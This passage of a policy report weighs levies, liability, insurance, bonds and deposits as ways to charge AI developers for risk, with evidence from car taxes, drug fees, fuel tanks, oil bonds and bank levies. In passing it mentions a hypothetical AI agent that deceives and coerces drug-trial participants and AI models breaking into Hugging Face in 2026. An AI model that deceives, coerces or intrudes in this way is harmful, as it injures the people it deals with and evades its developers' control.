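| Koh and Sanguanmoo | They agree at first, then the developer learns more | No | A moving limit with no charge below it |
| Weitzman | The firm knows its own costs and the regulator does not | Not considered | A charge or a limit, depending on the slopes |

A levy looks best when the regulator's estimate of the risk is reasonable, developers can pay, and their precautions matter. Limits look better when developers are very confident, the harm could exceed what they own, or that harm rises steeply with use. For the most capable AI systems, limits are probably better for catastrophic misuse and levies for everyday errors, so the same system might need both.

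Experience with real trials does little to settle the question. Guerreiro and colleagues cite conventional regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted since Britain began in 2015. But in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) finds little evidence after a decade that they are good policy. They seem to benefit the companies that take part, but nobody has shown that the resulting products benefit anyone else. Many sandboxes relax existing rules, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues would add a restriction.

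The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI regulatory sandboxes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), the European Commission was still working out the details in May 2026, and people still disagreed about whether the sandboxes would improve safety.

### Changing a levy as evidence arrives

A government can revise a levy just as it can revise a limit. The second-period tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model works because the regulator sets it after seeing the test result. In the example, the rate would start at $15 a licence and fall to $5 if the test showed that the system was safer than expected.

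The starting rate affects whether the developer gains by hiding a bad test result. If the rate starts at $15, hiding the result gains it nothing, because the rate stays above the $10 price and the developer still cannot profit from a release. If the rate starts at $8, the developer could hide the result and make $2 on every licence. At either rate, it might fake a good result, which would be worth $5 million across a million licences. A developer might also fake a result to win approval, so both policies need someone else to run or check the test.

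The rate should also fall only as far as the evidence justifies. In Gans's learning model, a 25% chance of harm drops to 14% if half of the population uses a system and no harm appears. If only 1% use it, the chance drops only to 24.8%. A law that cut the rate after every year without observed harm, however few people had used the system, would reward developers for not looking for harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo would base changes in their limit only on what the regulator itself has learned. Otherwise a developer might pause its work to win more lenient treatment. A levy needs the same protection, so its rate should depend on independent tests and reported incidents rather than the developer's forecasts.

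Gans mentions in a footnote that the government could instead charge for the expected harm and refund the money if no harm appeared, but the disagreement about risk would then affect the developer's decision again. To keep the average payment at $15 when there is a 10% chance of $150 of harm, the government would have to collect $150 a licence and refund it all if the system proved harmless. A developer that put the chance at 4% would expect to pay only $6 a licence on average and would release the system, just as it did under the ex post tax.

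## Should the money be taken before harm, after harm, or as a refundable deposit?

A government that charges for expected harm has to estimate that harm before it happens. If victims sue afterwards, a court can measure the actual damage, and the developer has to judge the risk for itself. But damages deter poorly when the harm exceeds what the developer owns, when nobody can prove who caused it, or when no court survives to hear the case. Several proposals try to fix this, including one in which the developer pays a deposit before release and gets it back if no harm follows.

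### Letting a court measure the harm

In the first example, a developer that was certain to pay for any $9 billion attack would do the $20 million of safety work before release, just as it would under a charge equal to expected harm. But under liability, no regulator has to know that the work cuts the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1%. Shavell sees this as liability's main advantage over a tax. It matters most when the danger depends on details that no tax schedule could list, such as the strength of a tanker's hull or how close a crane stands to passers-by. In a longer article, Shavell adds that liability is also cheaper to administer because courts act only when harm occurs.

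The weakness in Shavell's model is that victims may not sue, because they cannot trace the harm or because each has lost too little. If only half of attacks led to payment, the developer would still do the safety work, because it would cut expected damages from $45 million to $4.5 million. If fewer than about a quarter led to payment, the developer would release the system as it is.

Shavell finds that the best combination is full liability plus a tax equal to the expected harm that the developer doesn't pay for through lawsuits. When half of attacks lead to payment, that tax is $4.5 million. When only a fifth do, the developer skips the safety work, so the tax rises to $72 million, or 80% of $90 million. The developer would owe this amount for either version of the system, so the tax doesn't encourage safety work as lawsuits would have. The developer releases neither version, which prevents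 the dangerous release but also loses society the $11 million gain from the safe one.

Shavell expects taxes to work better for air pollution and liability to work better for most accidents. The law professor Gabriel Weil groups AI with the accidents. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, contrasts AI with climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it is easy to tax, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. He argues that one developer's AI system can be far more dangerous than another's, and that a victim can often identify the system that did the harm. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he calls liability a "misalignment tax" because developers pay more when their systems do things that nobody intended.

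This is convincing for an AI agent that mistreats patients in a drug trial, but less so for cyberattacks, because criminals can hide which model they used. Weil accepts that lawsuits will miss some harms, such as election interference, or the recklessness of a company that hurries because a rival's published research has helped others catch up. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that liability is also limited for foreign developers with few assets in the victim's country, and for governments, which often have legal immunity and respond more to political pressure than to costs.

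### When the harm is larger than the firm

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000. Such people engage in too much risky activity and take too little care.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a system with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay at most $100 million. If the release earns it $500 million, it will go ahead, even though the expected harm is twice that.

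Suppose that an $80 million precaution would halve the chance of disaster. On average, it would save society $500 million but the firm only $50 million, so the firm would not take it. The firm has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. A safeguard that limited the damage to $200 billion would lower the expected harm by $800 million but save the firm nothing, because the firm would go bankrupt either way.

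A charge on expected harm largely avoids this problem, as Shavell notes, because a firm can often afford the expected harm even when it could not pay for the actual harm. Here the charge would be $1 billion, or 1% of the firm's value, and the precaution would halve it. Even if the regulator underestimated the risk almost tenfold, the charge would still exceed what the firm expects to pay in damages.

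The liability rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil prefers strict liability, which already applies to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, because it rewards precautions that are not yet standard practice. But Shavell shows that negligence can work better on a firm that cannot pay in full. If courts treat the $80 million precaution as reasonable care, the firm will take it to avoid all $100 million of its expected damages. However, the firm then pays nothing for the remaining $500 million of expected harm, and negligence encourages only the precautions that a court knows to ask about.

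Whether AI companies are in this position depends on their size and on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested them against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily, while many start-ups probably could not. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concludes that other problems are at least as serious as inability to pay, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is a reason to doubt any purely financial deterrent, including a levy. But the $20 billion figure reflects what insurers could cover, and a disaster could cost more. Alphabet's net assets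 were in the hundreds of billions, so a $1 trillion disaster would exceed them too.

### Charging for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could be compensated. He would therefore make developers pay for the risk of such disasters when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

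In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. To cover that $2 billion, it awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss).

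These figures give the right incentive only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the developer had thought it only 10% likely, it would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* corrects for this. Each victim's punitive award is

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected harm that is too large to compensate, C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. E_P measures how much precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms. With a 10% chance of the near miss, C_T is $1 million, so each award rises to $200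 million and the total to $20 billion.

The rarer near misses are, the larger the awards must be, and eventually the firm cannot pay those either. For the $100 billion firm, a near miss with a 10% chance would call for a $10 billion award. At 1% the award would take everything the firm has, and at lower chances the threat deters less. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes the same point with a ratio. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they can cover only ten times that loss.

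The jury also has to estimate the 0.2%, so liability loses part of its advantage over a tax. Weil answers that every safety policy depends on an estimate like this, and that a jury makes it after seeing how the system failed. He thinks juries' errors will do little damage if the errors are not biased in one direction. That is true only if the firm can pay the highest awards. Otherwise it benefits from every award that is too low and avoids paying part of those that are too high.

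American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are many times the victim's loss. The award in the drug trial is 200 times the loss. Legislation could relax some of these rules, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks such awards might still violate the constitutional right to due process. He also suspects that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil concedes, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that developers might eliminate near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He relies on the E terms to prevent this, and they are among the hardest to estimate.

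### Insurance and shared liability

If the law requires a developer to buy insurance before release, the premium works like a recurring charge set by the insurer. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm, who expects to pay $1,000 without insurance. With $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000. Insurance also gives this person a stronger financial reason to be careful if the insurer can see how careful they are and adjusts the premium. If the insurer can't see this, insurance weakens that reason, and full cover removes it.

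Weil wants developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer who thinks the risk is tiny would then have to convince an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk. This addresses the overconfidence that makes payment after harm an unreliable deterrent.

However, insurers cannot cover the largest harms. If the $100 billion firm bought $20 billion of cover, its expected cost would rise only from $100 million to $120 million, and it would still skip the $80 million precaution. Insurers also know little about the risks. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose contributors include several insurers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies whose prices never accounted for it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. AI changes too fast for past losses to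 predict future ones well, so the report suggests basing prices on performance tests. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one fault could produce claims on many policies at once.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making rival developers pay whatever the responsible firm cannot. With six firms worth $100 billion each, up to $600 billion would be available after a $1 trillion disaster. The responsible firm would still save only $50 million by halving the risk, but its five rivals would save $250 million between them. The rivals would therefore have good reason to demand the $80 million precaution, or even pay for it, though each would prefer the others to pay. Friedman expects the firms to audit one another and share safety tools, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this.

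A disaster bad enough to ruin one AI company would probably reduce the value of the others, so the pool could shrink when victims needed it. Friedman would charge riskier companies more, judging risk by measures such as computation and revenue, but neither falls when a developer improves its filters. A company might also take more risks if others shared the cost. Friedman's main safeguard is to make that company spend everything it has before the others pay, although he would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse would set back safety research. The plan also depends on courts finding someone liable.

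### Investors and governments as insurers

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, and if a defined disaster occurred, the entity would use their money to pay for the damage. The developer's payments would include a surcharge based on an independent safety index. This surcharge is essential because a developer whose payments didn't depend on its conduct would have less reason to take care than one with no cover.

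The cover would be small compared with a major disaster. AI Frontiers assumes that the entity would lose 2% of its funds to disasters in an average year and that investors would want a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Their combined $50 million a year would protect against expected annual losses of $7 million to $10 million, and the cover would amount to at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion disaster. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. It also suggests that weak demand from investors would show that the risk is higher than developers assume, but investors might stay away because an AI disaster would also hit their technology shares.

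Trout and colleagues would have governments cover larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear power, insurers pay for roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry as a whole pays for about the next $13 billion, and the government pays for the rest. If the same limits applied to AI, companies and their insurers would bear only $13.5 million of the $1 billion expected harm in the example. Weil rejects this model because it is designed to compensate victims and gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Trout and colleagues reply that no government can credibly promise to withhold help after a catastrophe, so it should at least get something in return beforehand, such as premiums or security requirements.

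In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes a compulsory, risk-based fee for each large training run. In return, the government would cover damage that private insurers cannot. He notes that the fee amounts to a Pigouvian tax. Experts, including developers, would estimate the risks in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would pay more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. The government could exclude a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

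Honest experts can still be wrong, and the survey only helps if it asks the right questions. Trout criticises the fees nuclear operators paid for government cover because they were based on a plant's maximum power output, so operators had no reason to be careful once they had chosen a design. His own fee would have the same flaw if the survey asked about models of a given size, as his sample question does, but not about each developer's precautions.

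### A deposit that comes back

An assurance bond is money that a developer deposits before release and gets back if no harm follows, either over time or on evidence of safety. Similar arrangements are common in contracts. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) lists the performance bonds that building contractors post against delays and defects, and proposes deposits to protect the customers of AI agents. Those failures usually show up soon and harm someone who knows whom to blame, but harm to outsiders may appear later, and the victims may not know who caused it.

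Unlike a release charge, a deposit still affects the developer's decisions after release. Suppose a developer has deposited $4 billion, and each month of use brings a 1% chance of a $4 billion accident. Its expected loss is $40 million a month, the same as under a monthly charge for that harm. A repair that cut the danger by three-quarters would save it an average of $30 million a month. Without such a repair, it would withdraw a system that earned only $30 million a month. Deposits lose this advantage for published model weights, because the developer can no longer do much about the danger.

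The drawback is the cost of tying up the money. If the developer could earn 10% a year on it elsewhere and the deposit pays 4%, the $4 billion costs it another $20 million a month. If withdrawing the system released the deposit, it would withdraw once profit fell below $60 million a month, although society would gain from keeping the system running until profit fell to $40 million. More generally, a deposit of K that the developer loses with probability p costs it

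pK + cKT

on average, where c is the yearly cost of tying up the money and T is the number of years. Only the first term rewards care. When c is 6%, a deposit equal to the full harm costs more to hold for a year than the expected harm itself if the yearly chance of harm is below 6%. An established company that could borrow the money at 5% would lose only 1% a year, so deposits favour large developers over start-ups.

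Full deposits are therefore impractical for rare catastrophes. The $100 billion firm could not deposit $1 trillion, so requiring it would amount to a ban. If the firm owed nothing beyond a $20 billion deposit, it would count only 2% of the expected harm, or $20 million of the $1 billion. Holding the deposit would also cost $1.2 billion a year. *Resourced Authority* (2026) would cap a company's losses at the bond as long as its AI agent kept to its authorised uses. This gives the company a reason to keep the agent within those uses, but in the example it would cut the expected payment from $100 million to $20 million.

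A deposit from the firm's own funds does not change the total it can lose if it remains liable for everything else. A deposit helps mainly when the firm could otherwise shield its money from liability, for instance by releasing the system through a subsidiary with only $1 billion. In that case, a $20 billion deposit would raise the expected payment from $1 million to $20 million.

The closest formal theory is Shavell's 2005 analysis of minimum asset requirements, which bar people from a risky activity unless they own assets worth a set amount. Such a rule keeps out those with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but it also excludes some people whose activity is worth its risk. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an owner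 who could easily pay the $100,000.

The best minimum is always below the full harm. If the state lowers it slightly from that level, the newcomers still have almost the full harm at stake. Those who should have stayed out therefore do very little damage, while the others bring real benefits. Shavell also finds that a minimum can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, as may often be the case with AI developers.

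### Deciding when to return the money

If the law returns the deposit on a fixed date, the developer can behave well until then and loosen its filters the next day. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds the same weakness in a plan for the United States to show peaceful intentions by placing resources with a third party. The United States could wait until it got the resources back and then start a conflict.

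The law could instead return the deposit when independent tests show that the system is safe. Getting $20 billion back a year early would save the firm $1.2 billion, a strong incentive to do safety work but also to cheat on the tests, and equally so. A developer that considers disaster impossible expects to get its money back in any case, so it may care only about the refund date.

Someone also has to decide when the developer loses the deposit. A regulator that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find fault, so a different body should either make the decision or receive the money. AI Frontiers considers a similar decision for catastrophe bonds, where court judgments are accurate but slow. Payment could be quicker if it depended on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources, but such events may be poor signs of a catastrophe.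 AI Frontiers suggests freezing the money when such an event occurs and paying it out only after a court confirms liability.

The choice of event also determines how large the deposit must be. The table shows the smallest deposit that would make the $80 million precaution worthwhile for the firm if it faced no other liability. It assumes that near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, that the precaution halves both, and that inspectors would notice its absence half the time.

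| The firm loses the deposit after | Chance without the precaution | Chance with it | Deposit needed | Yearly cost of holding it at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.05% | $160 billion | $9.6 billion |
| A near miss | 1% | 0.5% | $16 billion | $960 million |
| An inspection that finds the precaution missing | 50% | 0% | $160 million | $9.6 million |

A deposit tied to inspections can be a thousand times smaller than one tied to a catastrophe. But it rewards only the precautions that inspectors check, so the regulator again has to know what a safe developer would do.

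## What happened when other industries were charged up front or year by year?

None of the AI levies described so far is based on how dangerous a system is, so evidence about how people respond to such a charge must come from other industries. Car taxes allow the most direct comparison of timing, because some European governments tax polluting cars once, at purchase, and others tax them every year.

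### Car taxes at purchase and car taxes every year

In January 2008 France began paying people who bought cleaner cars and charging people who bought dirtier ones. The buyer of a car that emitted less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre received €1,000, the buyer of one above 250 grams paid €2,600, and the amount changed in steps in between. In October 2006 Sweden introduced an annual car tax that rose smoothly with emissions, and Germany did the same in July 2009.

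In *Using Vehicle Taxes to Reduce Carbon Dioxide Emissions Rates*, Klier and Linn (2012) studied new registrations in the three countries around those dates. They compared versions of the same model, such as one with a small engine and one with a large engine, because a change in the model's popularity would affect both. To compare upfront and annual taxes, they assumed that a car lasts 12 years and that buyers discount future payments at 10% a year. A tax of about €147 a year then has a present value of €1,000.

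| Country | When the tax is due | Fall in sales for each extra €1,000 of tax, in present value | Estimated effect of the reform on new cars' average emissions | Actual change around the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | At purchase | 43% | –7.95 g/km | –8.70 g/km |
| Germany | Every year | 17% | –1.67 g/km | –1.55 g/km |
| Sweden | Every year | 7% | –0.57 g/km | –1.54 g/km |

The taxes differed in size, but the sales column compares charges of equal present value. By this measure, France's tax at purchase had about two and a half times the effect of Germany's annual tax and six times the effect of Sweden's. If buyers in all three countries were equally sensitive to each euro they considered, German buyers considered only two or three of the 12 annual payments, and Swedish buyers considered less than one.

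Other research is mixed on whether car buyers are this short-sighted. Gerlagh, van den Bijgaart and colleagues (2016), in *Fiscal Policy and CO2 Emissions of New Passenger Cars in the EU*, cite some studies in which buyers count only about three years of fuel savings and others in which they count all the savings.

The French tax differed from the others in more than its timing. Klier and Linn suggest that buyers may notice a tax more when it jumps by several hundred euros at a threshold, that they may doubt an annual tax will stay the same, or that French buyers simply have different tastes. The first explanation has some support. When France changed the amounts slightly in 2010, buyers' response was too weak to be statistically significant, even though the tax was still due at purchase. Buyers probably noticed the large, sudden reform more than this small adjustment.

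The Swedish estimate is also shaky. When Klier and Linn repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in a different year, they still found an effect about half as large as the original estimate, so seasonal buying habits explain at least some of the estimated effect.

Gerlagh and colleagues compared 15 EU countries from 2001 to 2010, allowing for lasting differences between countries, trends common to all of them, incomes and fuel taxes. Changes in purchase taxes cut the average emissions of new cars by 1.3%. Annual road taxes had no clear effect on the emissions of new diesel cars. Higher road taxes were associated with higher emissions from new petrol cars, the opposite of what one would expect, and the researchers are not sure why. The level of the road tax and its sensitivity to emissions tended to move in opposite directions, so their effects are hard to tell apart. When the researchers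 left out either one, the effect of the other shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

The two taxes in this study differed greatly in present value. In 2010, if one diesel car emitted 10% more than another, its purchase tax was typically higher by about 1.4% of the car's price, and its annual road tax by only about 0.03%. Over 12 years, at Klier and Linn's discount rate, the extra road tax adds up to 0.2% of the price, a seventh of the extra purchase tax. Even buyers who planned ahead perfectly had little reason to respond to the road tax, so the study is weak evidence that annual charges fail because they are annual.

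Short-sightedness is the factor in this evidence least likely to apply to AI, because a large developer employs people to forecast its costs and is unlikely to overlook nine or ten years of a levy. Doubt about whether the tax will last could still apply, because a developer that expects a repeal has good reason to discount the later payments. Company cars, which account for about half of new sales in Europe, would be a better comparison with AI than family cars, but Gerlagh and colleagues had no separate data on them.

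The car studies also measure mostly how customers responded, whereas an AI levy would aim mainly to change what developers do. In the French case, carmakers barely responded at first. By 2010, they had cut the emissions of cars just above a tax threshold by less than 1% more than those of cars just below it. In the published version of the study, *Using Taxes to Reduce Carbon Dioxide Emissions Rates of New Passenger Vehicles*, Klier and Linn (2015) report some evidence that the tax changed the mix of cars on offer. An AI developer could respond faster than a carmaker because tightening a filter is quicker than redesigning an engine, but these results don't show that it would.

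One lesson that does apply directly to AI is that a charge can lose much of its effect if it ignores how much a product is used. Gerlagh and colleagues cite an estimate that extra driving cancelled 44% to 71% of the energy that more efficient cars could have saved in Germany between 1997 and 2012. They prefer a fuel tax because driving produces about 80% of a car's lifetime emissions. Similarly, a discount on a release charge might lead an AI developer to halve the danger per user, but if it then tripled its users, the total risk from running the system would rise by half.

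France's experience also shows that discounts for safer products can cost more than planned. The government designed its scheme to pay for itself, but the scheme lost €225 million in 2008. Observers attributed the loss to an unexpectedly large response from buyers.

### Two fees for one medicine

Drug companies in the United States pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a one-time fee when they apply for approval of a new drug, and an annual fee for the same drug once it is approved. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives the amounts for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

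| Fee | 2026 fiscal year | 2027 fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Application that requires clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that does not | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual programme fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Different strengths of the same drug can count as separate products, but the FDA charges no more than five programme fees a year for one approved application, as Lachman Consultants' *Get Ready for PDUFA Program Fee Invoices for 2027* (2026) explains. A company therefore pays between about $417,000 and $2.1 million a year for each application. If it pays only one programme fee a year, those fees take 11 years to equal the application fee.

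These fees have the same structure as the combined charge on release risk and running risk, but the amounts don't depend on how dangerous a drug is. The fees pay for drug reviews, and the FDA sets them based on the money it needs and the number of applications it expects. It bases that number on a ten-year average of applications that paid the fee, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). Lachman Consultants suggest that the latest fees may have fallen because the agency lost staff or because applications had recovered after a few weak years, neither of which would make drugs safer. A company pays the same for a drug that damages the liver as for a harmless one, provided that both applications require clinical data.

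If the developer in the first example paid the drug fees on its dangerous AI system, it would still make about $35 million in the first year, so it would release the system. The FDA's power to refuse approval keeps dangerous drugs off the American market. The fees, like New York's assessments, help only by funding the regulator.

The drug fees show that a government can run both kinds of charge together for a large industry. They were due to bring in about $1.5 billion in the 2027 fiscal year, before adjustments for inflation and other factors. The rules also limit the number of charges for different versions of one product to five, and an AI levy would need a rule for this too. The limit works for drugs because different strengths of a tablet are much alike. Two versions of an AI model can differ far more, for example if only one of them can use the internet, so a similar limit could let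 a developer add dangerous versions at no extra cost.

### Flat fees and risk-based premiums for fuel tanks

Petrol stations provide better evidence on whether an annual charge encourages care. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with $1 million of cover for each incident. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide this cover. Owners typically paid a flat $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty it was, and a tax on petrol met most of the cost.

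By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses this difference to test what happens when the price of cover starts to depend on risk, with data on about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003.

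The private premiums varied greatly. In 2004, one large insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An earlier leak raised the price by 10% to 20%. An owner who installed a double-walled tank would save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years (present value at a 5% discount rate). The better tank cost only about $3,000 more, so it paid for itself, whereas under a flat fee the owner would have saved nothing on premiums.

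| State | What owners paid after the change | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | A private premium that varied with risk | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois | A flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Indiana | A flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to protect or replace old steel tanks by the end of 1998. But the rate fell further in Michigan than in Illinois, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years. An average clean-up costs $125,000, so the saving was about $400 million.

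Michigan achieved this without driving more petrol stations out of business than Illinois did. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. An extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year was too little to close a sound business that had cost $100,000 or more to set up, but it gave owners a reason to act sooner. Illinois lost many sites abruptly in 1999, just after the federal deadline. Michigan had no such drop because most of its substandard sites had already closed or improved their tanks.

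Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance reported fewer leaks only because they hid more. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a penalty of $11,000 a day, inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, and buyers of petrol stations normally tested the soil first.

The result still depends on one state's change of policy. Michigan also had older tanks than its neighbours, so it had more leaks to eliminate as the federal deadline approached, and some of its larger improvement might have happened without the change. However, its leak rate fell below that of Illinois in most years after the change, which is hard to explain by older tanks alone.

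This is the best evidence here for a recurring charge that varies with risk, because owners in all three states had cover throughout and the main change in Michigan was how they paid for it. It supports the earlier arguments that a flat fee does not reward care and that a charge tied to measured danger encourages early repair or withdrawal.

But insurers could check a fuel tank's age, material and walls, and they could learn from more than 1,500 leaks a year in Michigan alone. If ten AI developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would be one catastrophe a century on average, which is too few to show which safeguards deserve a discount. The evidence from fuel tanks therefore applies best to frequent failures, such as an AI agent that sends a payment to the wrong account or exposes a customer's files. A levy on catastrophic risk would have to rely on tests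 and near misses instead.

Governments that agree to cover AI disasters in return for safety requirements may be reluctant to enforce those requirements. The state funds nominally required owners to meet federal technical standards, but officials were reluctant to withhold money from owners who broke the rules, because that would have delayed the clean-up. William Foskett, a federal official, told the researchers, "Assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice."

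### Bonds for oil and gas producers in Texas

Many petrol stations are small businesses that could not pay for a serious leak. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines after a leak do not deter such firms well, because they can escape the fines by declaring bankruptcy. Small oil and gas producers can also avoid fines this way.

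Texas collects bonds from oil companies before they start to operate. In 2001, according to the American Economic Association, a new Texas law required producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers set each premium according to the producer's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. The requirement therefore combined features of a deposit and an insurance policy, since a producer paid for a guarantee without having to set aside the whole sum in cash.

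Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used administrative records to measure the requirement's effects. The requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of that production. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth.

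Deterrence worked here partly by changing which firms drilled, as Shavell's theory of minimum assets predicts. Under that theory, shutting out small firms causes a loss when their work is worth the risk. That loss seems to have been limited here, because firms still extracted most of the oil and gas.

The same shift might not make AI safer. The larger producers in Texas had better records, but the largest AI developers build the most capable systems, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to one of them. A bond that moved business from start-ups to the largest developers would favor companies that can pay for more damage but don't necessarily cause less. It would also leave fewer competitors in a market that already has few.

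Bonds are also better suited to harms small enough to insure. *Fueling Failure*, a study by the campaign group Public Citizen of the largest American oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020, puts the cost of cleaning up more than 57,000 wells at up to $10.3 billion, or about $180,000 a well. An insurer can price a loss of that size and a modest producer can afford to insure against it, but neither is true of a $1 trillion AI disaster. Bonds like those in Texas would suit AI start-ups whose products could do a few million dollars of damage, such as an agent that handles payments for small businesses.

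Even for oil wells, governments have often set bonds too low. The bankrupt companies that Public Citizen studied had bought $281 million in bonds but, by their own estimates, owed $1.6 billion for environmental damage. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that the bond amount in Texas depends on how many wells a company has, and that taxpayers may have to pay to plug the wells that bankrupt companies abandon. Because the amount doesn't depend on the condition of the wells, any incentive to take care has to come from the insurer's premium or the company's fear of losing the bond.

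### Levies on bank borrowing

After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many countries introduced levies on bank borrowing to make banks less likely to fail. A bank that relies heavily on borrowed money can go bankrupt after a small loss, because its shareholders have put in too little to absorb it. Borrowing therefore seemed a reasonable measure of risk, and the levy gave banks a reason to replace some of it with shareholders' money, known as equity.

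Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2019), in *Can taxes tame the banks?*, found that banks subject to the levies relied more on equity but also bought riskier assets, which offset part of the benefit. Any fall in total risk occurred mostly among banks that posed little or no threat to the financial system.

An example shows how the two changes can cancel out. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $95 of debt and $5 of equity, and the value of its assets typically moves by 2% a year. It fails if it loses more than $5, which is two and a half times the typical movement. The levy leads it to raise its equity to $8. If it then chooses assets that typically move by 3.2% a year, the loss needed to ruin it is still two and a half times the typical movement. The bank pays less tax but is about as likely to fail as before. In the 2013 version of the paper, Devereux and colleagues found that the riskier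 assets exactly offset the reduction in borrowing at banks that had little equity to begin with.

Taxes on cars had a milder side effect of this kind. Gerlagh and colleagues found that the changes in purchase taxes raised the share of diesel cars by 6.5 percentage points. The taxes targeted CO2, and diesel cars usually emit less of it than similar petrol cars. But they usually emit more nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air and which the government was not taxing, so some buyers increased this pollution by choosing diesel.

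AI developers would have similar opportunities. Suppose a levy on computation leads a developer to train a smaller model, and the developer compensates by giving the model live internet access and letting it work for days without supervision. The developer would owe less, even though the system might be just as dangerous. This could happen even if the developer weren't trying to avoid the levy and only wanted a product as useful as the one it had planned, just as a bank with more equity might still want the profits that riskier assets can bring.

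The comparison with banks is limited because substitution may be slower in AI and is harder to detect. A bank can change its assets quickly by buying and selling, while a developer may need months to find another way to make a smaller model equally capable, and might fail. Bank supervisors can learn from many banks and long records of losses, which AI regulators do not have.

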